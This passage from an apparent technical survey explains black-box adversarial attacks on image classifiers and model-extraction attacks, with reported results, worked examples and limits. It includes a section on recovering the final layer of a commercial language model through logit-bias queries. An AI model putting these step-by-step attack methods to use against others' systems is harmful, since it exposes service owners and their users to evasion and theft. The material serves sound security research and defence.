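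In one experiment, researchers added each of 1,000 Perlin noise patterns to 5,000 ImageNet photographs, changing pixel values by at most 16/255. With one of the patterns added, the error rate was 86.7% on VGG-19, 77.4% on ResNet-50, 73.2% on Inception v3, 58.2% on Inception ResNet v2 and 45.9% on an adversarially trained version of Inception ResNet v2. These figures include photographs that the networks mislabelled without the noise. Inception v3 mislabelled 22.3% without it, so the pattern caused errors on about two-thirds of the photographs that network had labelled correctly. For the adversarially trained network, the proportion was about a third. With purely random noise of the same size, Inception v3's error rate was typically only 27%.

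The 73.2% for Inception v3 comes from the best of the 1,000 patterns, and an attacker without access to the target would not know which one that was. The median pattern still reached 57.7%. The attacker could also choose a pattern by testing them on a public model first, since the success rates on different networks had correlations of at least 0.80. However, all five networks were trained on ImageNet, so the test does not show how well a pattern would work on a classifier with different training data. The noise also degraded the performance of YOLO v3, a network that locates objects in a picture instead of assigning one label to the whole picture.

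An attacker who relies on such noise has little control over which wrong label the classifier assigns. For about 80% of the Perlin patterns, even the most common wrong label applied to no more than a tenth of the images. Some patterns from a second noise generator, Gabor noise, which builds textures from repeated bands, were exceptions. With one of these, Inception v3 labelled 37.8% of the photographs it got wrong as "window screen".

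## Experiments with scores or labels from the target

An attacker who can query the target can try a change to the input, see what it does to the scores or the label, and adjust, while one who works only on a surrogate has to guess how the target will respond. Each query takes time and usually costs money, so researchers compare these attacks by how many queries they need and how large the final change is.

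### Estimating a gradient from scores

To measure how steeply the margin changes in one direction, the attacker moves the input a small distance σ that way, queries the target and divides the change in the margin by σ. Repeating this for q random directions u₁ to u_q, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, gives an estimate of the gradient:

Σᵢ [(m(x + σuᵢ) − m(x))/σ] × uᵢ

Here x is the input and m is the margin. In the two-feature classifier, the score at (3, 1) is 3. Suppose the random directions are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), and the step size σ is 0.1. A step from (3, 1) along each direction gives scores of 3.2 and 3.1, so the slopes are 2 and 1. The estimate is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (0.8, −0.6) = (2, 1), which is the exact gradient.

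Two directions are enough here because there are only two features. With d features, q random directions capture on average q/d of the gradient's squared length, so the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about √(q/d). For the image with 150,528 numbers, 100 score queries give a cosine of about 0.026. About 1,500 queries, which can be enough near a flat boundary, give a cosine of about 0.1. Where the boundary is curved, the attacker needs a new estimate at every step, so 100 steps with 1,500 queries each would take 150,000 queries.

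*Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, lists ZOO (2017) among the first published attacks to use scores in this way. Later attacks were mostly designed to reduce the number of dimensions. If the attacker changes each 4-by-4 block of pixels as a unit, the image has 9,408 dimensions, and an estimate from 100 queries has a cosine similarity of about 0.1 with the part of the gradient that such blocks can represent. This helps only if the blocks capture a good share of the gradient. Score-based estimates also fail when a defence masks the gradient, for instance by rounding the input.

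### Random search

An attacker can also search without using gradients, by proposing random changes and keeping those that reduce the margin. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) made this approach very efficient on images.

Under an L-infinity budget, their attack begins by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe it raises or lowers each colour channel by the full budget, at random. It then picks a square at a random position, chooses again at random whether to raise or lower each colour channel inside it, and queries the target. The attack keeps the new square if the margin falls and discards it otherwise. It repeats this until the margin drops below zero. On an image 224 pixels wide, the squares start at 50 pixels across and shrink to 3 over 10,000 queries.

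Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with a budget of 0.05 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 and at most 10,000 queries per image. Bandits and SignHunter, the two earlier attacks in the table, estimate the gradient or its signs. Each cell gives the average and median number of queries in successful attacks.

| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
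| Bandits | 957 / 218 | 727 / 136 | 394 / 36 |
| SignHunter | 471 / 95 | 129 / 39 | 95 / 43 |
| Square Attack | 197 / 24 | 73 / 11 | 31 / 1 |

Square Attack failed on 0.3% of the images for Inception v3 and on none for the other two. The median of 1 query for VGG-16 means that the initial stripes alone fooled it on at least half the images, before the attacker had received any output from it.

Much of the saving in queries comes from knowing how image networks work in general, which requires no knowledge of the particular target. Convolutional filters read small square patches, so changing a square of pixels uniformly shifts their outputs more than changing the same number of scattered pixels. On ResNet-50, a version of the attack that changed scattered pixels in independent directions needed 401 queries on average. Gathering the pixels into squares cut this to 153, and using one direction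 per colour channel cut it to 73.

Square Attack also works on some models that defeat white-box attacks by masking the gradient, because it only checks whether the margin fell. One digit classifier, adversarially trained against L-infinity changes, kept 59.8% accuracy under PGD with 100 random restarts and an L2 budget of 2, but Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 16.7%.

The counts in the table depend on allowing a large change to each image, however. A change of 0.05 is about 13/255, more than three times what RobustBench allows for ImageNet. Zheng and colleagues varied the limit for 16 score-based attacks on ResNet-50. At 1/255 the best attack fooled the network on only 31% of images, while at 32/255 all but one reached 100%. Square Attack also needs many more queries when the limit is on the L2 norm of the change. With a limit of 5, it averaged 616 queries for ResNet-50 and 1,100 for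 Inception v3, where it failed on 7.1% of the images.

In Zheng and colleagues' ranking, Square Attack was the best random search and SignHunter the best attack that estimates gradients, but attacks that combined scores with a surrogate beat both. MCG ranked first for both targeted and untargeted attacks, with PRGF close behind. These combined attacks take a promising direction from the surrogate and correct it using the target's scores, so they succeed with fewer queries and smaller changes. Counting only queries somewhat understates the work they require, because someone must first train the surrogate. An attacker who can download a suitable model avoids almost all of that extra work.

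Zheng and colleagues also found that some images resisted every attack or needed far more queries than others, and that two newer networks, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16, were harder to attack than ResNet-50 and VGG-19. They attribute the first finding to the decision boundary, which looked farther from the hard images, and the second to the boundary being less fragmented in the newer networks. The first explanation is almost certainly right, but the second is based on two-dimensional slices through the boundary, and how fragmented these look depends on the directions chosen.

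### What a label reveals

In the two-feature classifier, every input within 1.34 of (3, 1) is positive. An attacker who sees only labels and tries small changes there gets the same label each time, so they cannot tell which directions lead toward the boundary. An attacker who sees the score could tell. At the boundary, about half of all directions lead to each label, so each query gives the label-only attacker some information about the boundary's orientation.

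Label-only attacks therefore usually start from an input that the target already gets wrong, such as random noise or a photograph of something else, and work back towards the original. Boundary Attack, which *Back in Black* calls the first prominent attack of this kind, took random steps along the boundary and gradually moved closer. It used very little of what earlier queries had revealed. HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright published in 2019, repeats four steps:

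1. Binary-search along the line between the wrongly labelled input and the original until the boundary is found.
2. Query B random points a small distance δ from that boundary point, and use the labels to estimate which direction leads away from the correct class.
3. Step in that direction, further into the wrongly labelled region.
4. Binary-search back towards the original, which normally ends at a closer boundary point.

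The estimate in the second step is

v = (1/B) × Σᵢ φ(z + δuᵢ) × uᵢ

where z is the boundary point, the uᵢ are random directions of length 1, and φ is +1 if the target gives a label that the attacker wants and −1 if it does not. (The full method also subtracts the average of the φ values, which reduces the error when most of the labels agree.)

In the two-feature example, the first search along x1 ends near (1.5, 1). Suppose the attacker then tries the directions (0.6, 0.8), (0.8, −0.6), (−0.6, 0.8) and (0, −1). The first two lead to positive labels and the other two to negative ones. Subtracting the first two directions and adding the other two gives (−2, −0.4), which is about 15 degrees from the true direction, (−2, −1). A step of length 1 in the estimated direction, followed by a search back towards (3, 1), reduces the distance from 1.5 to about 1.45. The minimum is 1.34, so the attacker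 has removed almost a third of the excess distance with four labels and one more binary search.

### Searching for the shortest ray

Another family of attacks searches over directions from the original input. For any direction θ, let g(θ) be the distance the attacker has to move the input before the label becomes wrong. The attacker looks for the θ with the smallest g(θ). In the example, g(θ) is 1.5 if the attacker only lowers x1, 3 if they only lower x2, and 1.34 in the best direction.

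Unlike the label, g usually changes gradually as the direction turns, so the attacker can estimate its slope. OPT, an attack from 2019, used a binary search to measure g for every direction it tried. Its successor, Sign-OPT, only checks whether a small turn makes g larger or smaller, which takes one query. The attacker goes the old distance in the new direction and looks at the label. For example, if g = 1.5 along (−1, 0), going 1.5 along a slightly tilted direction, proportional to (−1, −0.1), ends at about (1.51, 0.85). That point is negative, so the boundary must be closer in the tilted direction.

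Sign-OPT adds up the random turns that shortened the distance and subtracts those that lengthened it. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors*, worked out how good the resulting estimate is. With q random directions at right angles to each other, the average squared cosine between the estimate and the true gradient of g is

(1/d) × (2(q − 1)/π + 1).

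With exact slopes along the same directions, the squared cosine would be q/d. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels and 200 directions, it is 0.065 with exact slopes and 0.042 with only their signs. Knowing only the signs thus reduces the squared cosine by about a third, and the attacker can make up for this by trying 1.57 times as many directions. Most of the extra queries needed when the attacker sees only labels must therefore go to reaching the boundary and to the binary searches needed to stay on it.

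Both kinds of estimate get worse as d grows. RayS, from 2020, avoids estimating a gradient and is the closest label-only counterpart to Square Attack. It considers only directions that change every pixel value by the same amount, up or down. It starts with every value going up, reverses one block of values at a time, and keeps the reversal if g falls. The blocks start large and get smaller.

### Adding a surrogate or a smaller search space

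A surrogate can supply better directions than random ones. Ma and colleagues compute the gradient of a surrogate's margin at the surrogate's boundary and include it among the directions to test on the target. Their main method, Prior-OPT, uses extra queries to measure the slope of g along the surrogate's direction accurately. If the surrogate is misleading, that slope is close to zero and the direction gets little weight.

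The surrogate can improve the estimate even if its direction is almost perpendicular to the true gradient. By Ma and colleagues' approximation, one surrogate helps if the squared cosine of the angle between the two is above 2/(πd). For the image with 150,528 numbers, the cosine only has to be above about 0.002, which corresponds to an angle within an eighth of a degree of a right angle. The formula leaves out the extra queries, so the practical threshold is higher.

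*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) keeps this approach and adds momentum. Its attack, ARS-OPT, uses earlier steps to predict a point slightly ahead of the current direction and estimates the slope there. PARS-OPT also uses surrogates, and ARS-OPT-S draws its random directions from a space of 9,408 dimensions. The paper compares these attacks with 13 others on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the average L2 distance between the original and the adversarial example, so lower is better. Prior-OPT and PARS-OPT each had two surrogates.

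| Attack | Inception-v4, 2,000 queries | Inception-v4, 10,000 | Inception-v4, targeted, 20,000 | Swin, 2,000 queries | Swin, 10,000 | Swin, targeted, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 44.53 | 11.65 | 19.52 | 45.86 | 10.64 | 12.75 |
| Sign-OPT | 48.23 | 8.79 | 16.28 | 53.40 | 9.90 | 19.95 |
| ARS-OPT | 46.60 | 9.30 | 12.69 | 41.91 | 7.21 | 6.96 |
| ARS-OPT-S | 25.02 | 3.92 | 7.38 | 23.04 | 3.99 | 3.79 |
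| Prior-OPT | 13.42 | 3.12 | 17.98 | 17.98 | 4.90 | 18.33 |
| PARS-OPT | 9.91 | 3.05 | 12.32 | 12.73 | 3.23 | 6.90 |

Momentum alone gave mixed results in untargeted attacks. It clearly helped against Swin, but against Inception-v4, ARS-OPT did slightly worse than Sign-OPT. Xu and colleagues prove that an idealized version of ARS-OPT converges faster than Sign-OPT if g is smooth and convex, but there is no reason to expect this of a neural network.

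Surrogates made a much larger difference, especially early on. After 2,000 queries, PARS-OPT's changes were less than a third as large as ARS-OPT's. By 10,000 queries, ARS-OPT-S, which uses no surrogate, had nearly caught up with PARS-OPT, and in targeted attacks it was well ahead. Its only advantage over ARS-OPT is the assumption that useful changes to an image are fairly smooth, which is general knowledge about images that any attacker has.

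The choice of surrogates matters too. Against Swin, a transformer, Prior-OPT was still at a distance of 39.45 after 2,000 queries when its only surrogate was ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Adding ConViT, which is partly a transformer, reduced the distance to 17.98. With five surrogates, Ma and colleagues found a distance of 12.07 after 2,000 queries and 2.58 after 10,000.

Xu and colleagues also attacked CLIP, a model that matches images with text and, unlike the surrogates, was not trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. They counted an attack as successful if the L2 distance was below √(0.001d), equivalent to changing every value by about 0.03. After 10,000 queries, ARS-OPT had succeeded on 30.7% of images, and PARS-OPT with ResNet-50 and ConViT on 78.8%. This is some of the better evidence that a surrogate can help even when its training differs considerably from the target's,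 at least if the attacker can use the target's labels to correct it.

### Label-only attacks with small query budgets

Most label-only attacks use their queries to improve a poor starting direction. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents DPAttack, which looks for a better starting direction without querying the classifier. It divides the original image into small blocks and measures how much each spatial frequency varies from block to block. It then generates random noise with the same profile and keeps only the signs of the noise, so that every pixel value goes up or down by the same amount.

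On ResNet-50, the average L-infinity distance to the boundary was 0.078 in these directions, 0.363 in the direction of ordinary random noise, and 0.518 in RayS's starting direction. With a budget of 0.05, DPAttack is therefore close to succeeding before it has obtained any information about the target.

It then improves the direction much as RayS does, but instead of cutting the image into equal blocks, it reverses the signs of runs of neighbouring values that already share a sign. An image with about 150,000 values has only about 6,000 to 20,000 such runs. The table shows the percentage of 200 ImageNet photographs on which each attack fooled ResNet-50. ADBA is a version of RayS that uses fewer queries, and the DPAttack figures are for the version that chooses its block size during the attack.

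| Queries allowed | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0 | 16.5 | 22.5 | 55.0 |
| 100 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 49.5 | 66.0 |
| 500 | 20.5 | 70.5 | 87.5 | 92.0 |
| 1,000 | 20.5 | 89.5 | 93.5 | 97.5 |
| 5,000 | 21.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

With so few photographs, differences of a few points could be due to chance, but DPAttack's lead at 50 queries is far too large for that. The lead depends on the target. With 1,000 queries against adversarially trained networks, DPAttack succeeded on 48.5% of ImageNet images and RayS on 44.5%. On CIFAR-10, the rates were 21.0% and 20.5%.

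Liu and colleagues' theory explains part of this. For a CIFAR-10 image, an attacker who tries random combinations of increases and decreases in pixel values needs about 15 trillion of them to have an even chance of reaching a cosine of 0.1 with the gradient. Liu and colleagues prove that reversing blocks of these changes and keeping the reversals that help, as RayS does, leads towards the direction of the fast gradient sign method, as long as the attack usually picks blocks that matter.

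The explanation given for DPAttack's good start, that networks are most sensitive to the frequencies that vary most in ordinary images, is less convincing. For the brightness channel, which matters much more than colour, the correlation between sensitivity and variation was 0.81 for a vision transformer and 0.70 for an adversarially trained network, but only 0.03 for ResNet-50. Yet DPAttack starts very well against ResNet-50, so something else must be helping.

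### Targeted attacks with labels

For a targeted attack, the starting input must already have the label the attacker wants. RayS has no way to search for such an input. In tests reported in *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), it never succeeded in a targeted attack on ImageNet within 5,000 queries.

GuidedRay starts from a photograph of the target class. It changes every pixel value in the original by the same amount, up where the photograph's value is higher and down where it is lower. One query shows whether the classifier gives the result the desired label. If not, GuidedRay rotates, crops or recolours the photograph, or adds noise to it, and tries again. Once a pattern of increases and decreases works, it continues with RayS's block-by-block search.

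Yuan and colleagues tested how much the photograph helps. On ImageNet, directions towards a picture of the target class led to the desired label 10.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% for directions towards a picture of another class. They then ran the whole attack on 1,000 images from each dataset, with one photograph of the target class for each. The table gives success rates in percent, and the last column shows the best of five earlier label-only attacks.

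| Dataset, network and L-infinity budget | 500 queries | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 | Best earlier attack, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, 0.03 | 14.4 | 31.3 | 69.5 | 81.0 | 69.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50, 0.03 | 2.3 | 5.3 | 21.6 | 30.4 | 26.1 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121, 0.2 | 17.1 | 24.6 | 35.6 | 40.2 | 35.5 |

The attack failed on most ImageNet images, even with a budget of a fifth of the brightness range, which is plainly visible. But with 30 photographs of the target class instead of one, which anyone could find through an image search, GuidedRay's success rate at 5,000 queries rose from 40.2% to 77.4%. Adversarial training was a much bigger obstacle. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, GuidedRay succeeded 5.7% of the time with 5,000 queries, compared with 1.3% for the best earlier attack.

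### Queries by kind of access

Few researchers test every kind of access on the same target, so the table combines several experiments. The two ResNet-50 rows can be compared with each other, as can the CLIP rows. All are for untargeted attacks on ImageNet photographs.

| Access to the target | Attack | Target | Budget | Queries | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Best combination in BlackboxBench, using five surrogates | 17 networks, including the surrogates | L-infinity, about 0.03 | 0 | 78.5% on average |
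| Scores | Square Attack | ResNet-50 | L-infinity, 0.05 | Average 73, median 11 | 100% |
| Labels | DPAttack | ResNet-50 | L-infinity, 0.05 | Average 180, median 39 | 100% |
| Labels | ARS-OPT | CLIP | L2, √(0.001d) | 2,000 | 16.2% |
| Labels | ARS-OPT | CLIP | L2, √(0.001d) | 10,000 | 30.7% |
| Labels and two surrogates | PARS-OPT | CLIP | L2, √(0.001d) | 2,000 | 48.7% |
| Labels and two surrogates | PARS-OPT | CLIP | L2, √(0.001d) | 10,000 | 78.8% |

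Attacking ResNet-50 took about 2.5 times as many queries on average with labels alone as with scores. The bound on bits per query would allow a far wider gap, but Square Attack uses the scores from each query only to decide whether the margin fell, which is one bit. Scores still help because they provide that bit at any input, while a label-only attacker has to be near the boundary to get it.

The gap looks wider under L2. Square Attack needed an average of 1,100 queries to fool Inception v3 with a perturbation budget of 5. Against the similar Inception-v4, the best label-only attacks without surrogates took between 6,000 and 8,000 queries to bring the average distance below 5, and PARS-OPT with two surrogates took between 2,000 and 4,000. These figures give only a rough idea of the difference because an average distance is not a success rate.

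Withholding scores therefore hinders the attacker only modestly when every pixel may change by 5% of the brightness range. It hinders the attacker more when the change must be small, but a good surrogate offsets much of this disadvantage.

### What the tests leave out

In nearly all these experiments, the target answers instantly, without error, and as often as the attacker likes. A real service may limit how often it can be queried. At one query a second, attacking a single image takes little more than a minute with Square Attack's average of 73 queries, but almost three hours with 10,000.

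Noise in the target's answers harms some stages of an attack more than others. If each label is wrong with probability p, an estimate that averages many labels needs about 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many queries to be as reliable, which is 1.6 times as many at an error rate of 10% and 25 times as many at 40%. A binary search is more fragile, since one wrong label can make it fail. Label-only attacks are the most exposed to natural noise, because they send most of their queries close to the boundary, where a slight disturbance changes the label. A defender can also add noise or distort the scores deliberately.

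The attackers in these tests also work on images that already have the size the network expects. A service that shrinks a large photograph before classifying it would blur away stripes one pixel wide, and an attacker who did not know the final size would have to guess how wide to make them. Ordinary image files also round brightness to steps of 1/255, and PARS-OPT's average distance of 3.05 on Inception-v4 corresponds to a typical change of 1.5 steps per value. Attacks that rely on even smaller changes may lose some of their advantage when the attacker has to upload a file.

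The usual counts weight all queries equally. *Blacklight* (2020), which proposes a way to detect these attacks, points out that nearly all their queries are slight variations on one image. A service that noticed this pattern could block the account long before the attacker reached the query budget, so an attacker who expects this must consider which queries get flagged as well as how many they send.

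## Experiments in copying or inferring the model

A query attack needs new queries for every image, whereas an attacker who copies the target, as Papernot and colleagues did with their rough surrogates, needs queries only to build the copy. Other researchers have tried to copy the target much more closely, in some cases by recovering its weights.

### Accuracy, fidelity and equivalence

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three things an attacker might want from a copy of a target model. Task accuracy is how often the copy gives the correct label. Fidelity is how often it gives the target's label, right or wrong. Functional equivalence means that the copy gives the target's output on every possible input. If the target labels 90 of 100 images correctly, a copy that labels all 100 correctly is more accurate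 than the target but has a fidelity of 90%.

An attacker who has suitable unlabelled images can train an accurate copy of a classifier with few queries. Jagielski and colleagues copied a CIFAR-10 network that was 95.75% accurate, using a training method that also learns from unlabelled images. The copy reached 88.0% accuracy with 250 queries and 93.3% with 4,000. A copy trained only on the 250 labelled images reached 53.4%. The attacker had all of the target's training images, though, and lacked only the labels.

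They also copied a much larger network, trained on a billion Instagram images. After about 130,000 queries, the best copy's top five guesses included the target's label for 88.2% of ImageNet photographs. The same kind of network trained on ImageNet's public labels reached 86.3% without any queries, so copying raised agreement by only 1.9 percentage points.

High fidelity is much harder to reach by training. In an experiment on pictures of clothing, Jagielski and colleagues gave the attacker the target's exact training setup except for the random numbers that set the starting weights and the order of the images. The copies' fidelity was 93.4% on ordinary test images, 67.1% on adversarial examples made on the target and 60.2% on random noise. Using the target's own random numbers raised fidelity only to 93.7% on test images and 73.6% on adversarial examples, because the graphics processors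 still introduced some randomness. Trained copies are therefore less faithful on adversarial examples, the inputs the attacker cares about, than on ordinary images.

### Solving for the weights

An attacker can recover all the weights of some simple models. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, started with logistic regression, which computes a linear score s and returns the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The attacker can calculate s from p, because s = ln(p/(1 − p)). Each query then gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and bias, so d + 1 queries are enough for d features.

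With more classes or a hidden layer, the equations are no longer linear. The attacker then fits a model to the returned probabilities, much as in ordinary training. If the target returns only labels, the attacker can train a model on those, choosing new queries near the current copy's decision boundary. The table gives the average number of queries across several small datasets and how often the copy agreed with the target on test data.

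| Target | Queries with probabilities | Agreement | Queries with labels only | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 | 100% | 827 | over 99% |
| Logistic regression, several classes | 260 | 100% | 26,000 | over 99.9% |
| Network with 20 hidden neurons | 5,410 | over 99.9% | 108,200 | 99.2% |

When the probabilities were withheld, copying a model took 20 to 100 times as many queries. In attacks on ResNet-50 with a large L-infinity budget, withholding scores multiplied the average number of queries by only about 2.5. The targets are very different, but hiding scores probably protects a model from copying more than it protects the model's users from adversarial examples.

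Rounding the probabilities had less effect. Rounding to four or five decimal places did not affect the attack on logistic regression with several classes. Rounding to two or three made the copies less exact, but they were still far better than copies made from labels alone.

The two-feature classifier shows why rounding is a weak defence against evasion in particular. Its scores at (3, 1), (4, 1) and (3, 2) are 3, 5 and 4, so its probabilities, rounded to two decimals, would be 0.95, 0.99 and 0.98. An attacker who solves for the parameters from these rounded values gets weights of about 1.65 and 0.95 instead of 2 and 1, and an offset of −2.96 instead of −4. The copy is poor, but the shortest move to its boundary still takes (3, 1) to about (1.66, 0.23), where the true score is −0.45 and the label has changed. That move has length 1.55, compared with 1.34 for the shortest move to the true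 boundary.

Tramèr and colleagues also tested their attacks on models they had trained through their own accounts on Amazon's and BigML's commercial services. Copying a digit classifier on Amazon took 650 queries and 70 seconds and cost seven cents, and the copy agreed with the original on every input tested. For other models, Amazon sorted each numerical feature into bins before classifying and did not disclose the bins' edges. The researchers found the edges by changing one feature at a time until the output jumped, so an attacker can recover a service's preprocessing as well as its model's weights.

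BigML's models were decision trees, which apply a series of tests to the input and return the label and confidence stored at the end of the path it follows. The attacker has no equations to solve here, but the confidence value often differs for each path, so it can identify the path an input took. The researchers changed features and watched for new confidence values to reconstruct a credit-scoring tree with 26 endpoints in 1,150 queries.

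### Inferring the architecture

An attacker who trains a surrogate must choose its architecture. In *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*, Oh et al. (2017) tested whether the target's architecture can be inferred from its answers. They trained thousands of digit classifiers that differed in 12 respects, including the number of layers, the training algorithm and the share of the data used. They then trained another network, the metamodel, to predict these properties from a classifier's answers to a fixed set of 100 images.

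Random guessing would have been right 34.9% of the time on average. The metamodel was right 73.4% of the time when given the probabilities for all ten digits, and 69.7% when given only a ranking of the digits. Accuracy rose to 80.1% when the researchers also optimised the 100 images to bring out differences between classifiers. The label a network gave to one specially made image was enough to tell, with 94.8% accuracy, whether the network contained max pooling (which keeps only the largest value in each small patch).

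Oh and colleagues' conclusion that 100 single labels already reveal a great deal holds for the least likely label, which gave 54.4%. The most likely label, which is the one services return, gave only 39.5% on ordinary images. Good classifiers mostly agree on the right answer, so their top labels reveal little about how they differ.

Using 19 public ImageNet networks from five architecture families, Oh and colleagues identified an unseen network's family from 100 queries with 90.4% accuracy. They then used other members of that family to make adversarial examples. Knowing the architecture made the attack slightly more effective.

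| What the attacker knew | Images mislabelled |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so used several families | 82.2% |
| The family predicted from queries | 85.7% |
| The true family | 86.2% |
| The target itself | 100% |

The predicted family was almost as useful as the true one, but both closed only about a fifth of the gap to white-box access. Matching the family was not always best. Against SqueezeNet, a family of very small networks, examples made on a mixture of families caused more errors than examples made on other SqueezeNets (70% versus 64%). An attacker with 100 queries might do better to use them to attack the image directly, since DPAttack fooled ResNet-50 on 66% of photographs with 100 labels and no surrogate.

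### Weights from the kinks in a network

Most work on recovering the weights of neural networks relies on the ReLU, a common component that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from ReLUs is linear within each small region of the input space, and its slopes change only where a neuron switches on or off.

Suppose one neuron computes 2x1 + x2 − 4, applies the ReLU, and has its result multiplied by 3 in the next layer. The neuron contributes nothing on one side of the line 2x1 + x2 = 4, while on the other side its contribution to the output grows by 6 for each unit of x1 and 3 for each unit of x2. An attacker who measures the output's slopes on both sides finds that they differ by 6 and 3, so the neuron's weights are in the ratio 2 to 1. The attacker doesn't need to know the overall scale, because doubling a neuron's incoming weights and offset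 and halving its outgoing weight leaves every output the same. The attacker still has to work out which side the neuron is active on, since other neurons contribute to the slopes on both sides.

Jagielski and colleagues recovered networks with one hidden layer from their logits. A network with 12,500 weights took about 150,000 queries and one with 100,000 weights about 1.2 million, or roughly 12 queries per weight. The smaller copy agreed with its target on all 10,000 test images and the larger one on all but two. A version of the attack that corrected errors by training worked on networks with up to 400,000 weights. Adversarial examples made on these copies fooled the targets every time.

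The method needs logits with full 64-bit precision, and the researchers acknowledge that noisy or partial outputs defeat it. Jagielski and colleagues also prove that, for some networks only 3k neurons wide, any method needs on the order of p^k queries, where p is the number of values each feature can take. For 256 levels of brightness and a width of 30, that is about 10²⁴ queries. These networks respond to only a tiny share of all inputs, so they are unlike the ones people train.

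### Recovering weights from labels

When the target returns only labels, most kinks are invisible, because the label stays the same on both sides. But the decision boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces, and it bends where it meets a kink. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, showed how to recover the weights from these bends, one layer at a time:

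1. Find a point on the boundary by binary search, and move along the flat piece until it bends.
2. Measure the direction of the boundary on each side of the bend.
3. Repeat this many times and group the bends that the same neuron caused. Together they determine the neuron's weights, except for their common sign.
4. Find the sign by walking along the boundary away from the bend on both sides. On the side where the neuron is active, neurons in later layers change faster, so the next bend they cause tends to come sooner.

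In the label-only attack by Carlini and colleagues, the number of queries and the computing time grow polynomially with the size of the network. Earlier label-only attacks needed exponential time and had recovered networks of at most four neurons. Carlini and colleagues tested their method on a CIFAR-10 network with 832 hidden neurons and 935,370 parameters.

This was not a full black-box extraction. To save time, the researchers computed the directions of the boundary from the network's actual weights, skipped the grouping step after checking that it worked, and assumed at each layer that the attacker had already recovered the earlier layers perfectly. They later added a complete black-box attack, but on an untrained, artificial network whose weights made the signs unusually easy to find.

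The method may also not be polynomial for all ordinary networks. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, point out that the attacker can locate a neuron only by seeing it switch between active and inactive. A single neuron that is almost always active can block the attack, and finding an input that turns such a neuron off becomes exponentially harder with depth. They propose inferring the neuron's weights from their effect on the next layer.

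In September 2026, Ito, Miura and Todo reported the first complete label-only extraction of trained deep networks in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each and were trained on digits and on pictures of clothing. They found the signs without further queries by comparing angles at bends they had already collected. The copies gave the same label as their targets on 98.5% to 100% of random inputs.

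These networks have only about 14,000 parameters, but the attack took about 5.3 billion queries for each network with four hidden layers and about 106 billion for each with six. Nearly all of these queries went into collecting bends. Each bend took about 265,000 queries because the attacker has to locate the boundary separately along each of 784 pixels. At 1,000 queries a second, attacking one of the smaller networks would take two months, and one of the larger ones more than three years. The attacker must also know the architecture and be able to submit inputs with far more precision than an image file allows.

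Attacks that copy a model are improving quickly. *Normal Alignment* (2026) gives another way to recover the signs without trying exponentially many combinations. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) reports that label-only attacks now also work on convolutional networks that average over patches of the image. Attacks on networks with max pooling still need the raw outputs.

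### The last layer of a commercial language model

A language model is also a classifier, whose classes are the possible next tokens, or pieces of text, of which there may be 100,000. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of some of OpenAI's models. The result is now mainly of historical interest because the interfaces have changed.

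The final layer turns a list of h internal numbers into one logit per token. Since h is much smaller than the number of tokens, the logits can't all vary independently. If h were 2, the attacker could write the logits for nearly any third prompt as a combination of those for the first two. To find h, the attacker collects logits for many prompts and counts how many of the lists are linearly independent. The attacker can also use the lists to recover the final layer's weights, up to a linear transformation.

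The services returned log-probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but they let users add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues varied this bias to work out the full set of logits. For under $20, they recovered the whole final layer of two small models, ada and babbage, and confirmed that their hidden dimensions h were 1,024 and 2,048 respectively. They also found h for gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost less than $2,000. After they disclosed the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to prevent it or make it more expensive.

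The attack would still have been possible without log-probabilities if the service had kept accepting biases. When a service returns only the top token from a vocabulary of 100,000, each answer carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits. Determining 100,000 independent logits to a thousandth of their range takes about 10 bits each, or a million bits in total, so the attacker needs at least 60,000 queries for one prompt. Later prompts could take fewer queries once the attacker knows how the logits depend on one another.

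None of this would have produced an adversarial example directly, because the attackers had the weights of only one layer.

### Explanations as a leak

Some services explain their decisions by showing how much each feature influenced the result. The explanation is often the gradient of the score with respect to the input. For a linear classifier, a single gradient contains all the weights. For the two-feature classifier, the gradient is (2, 1) at every input.

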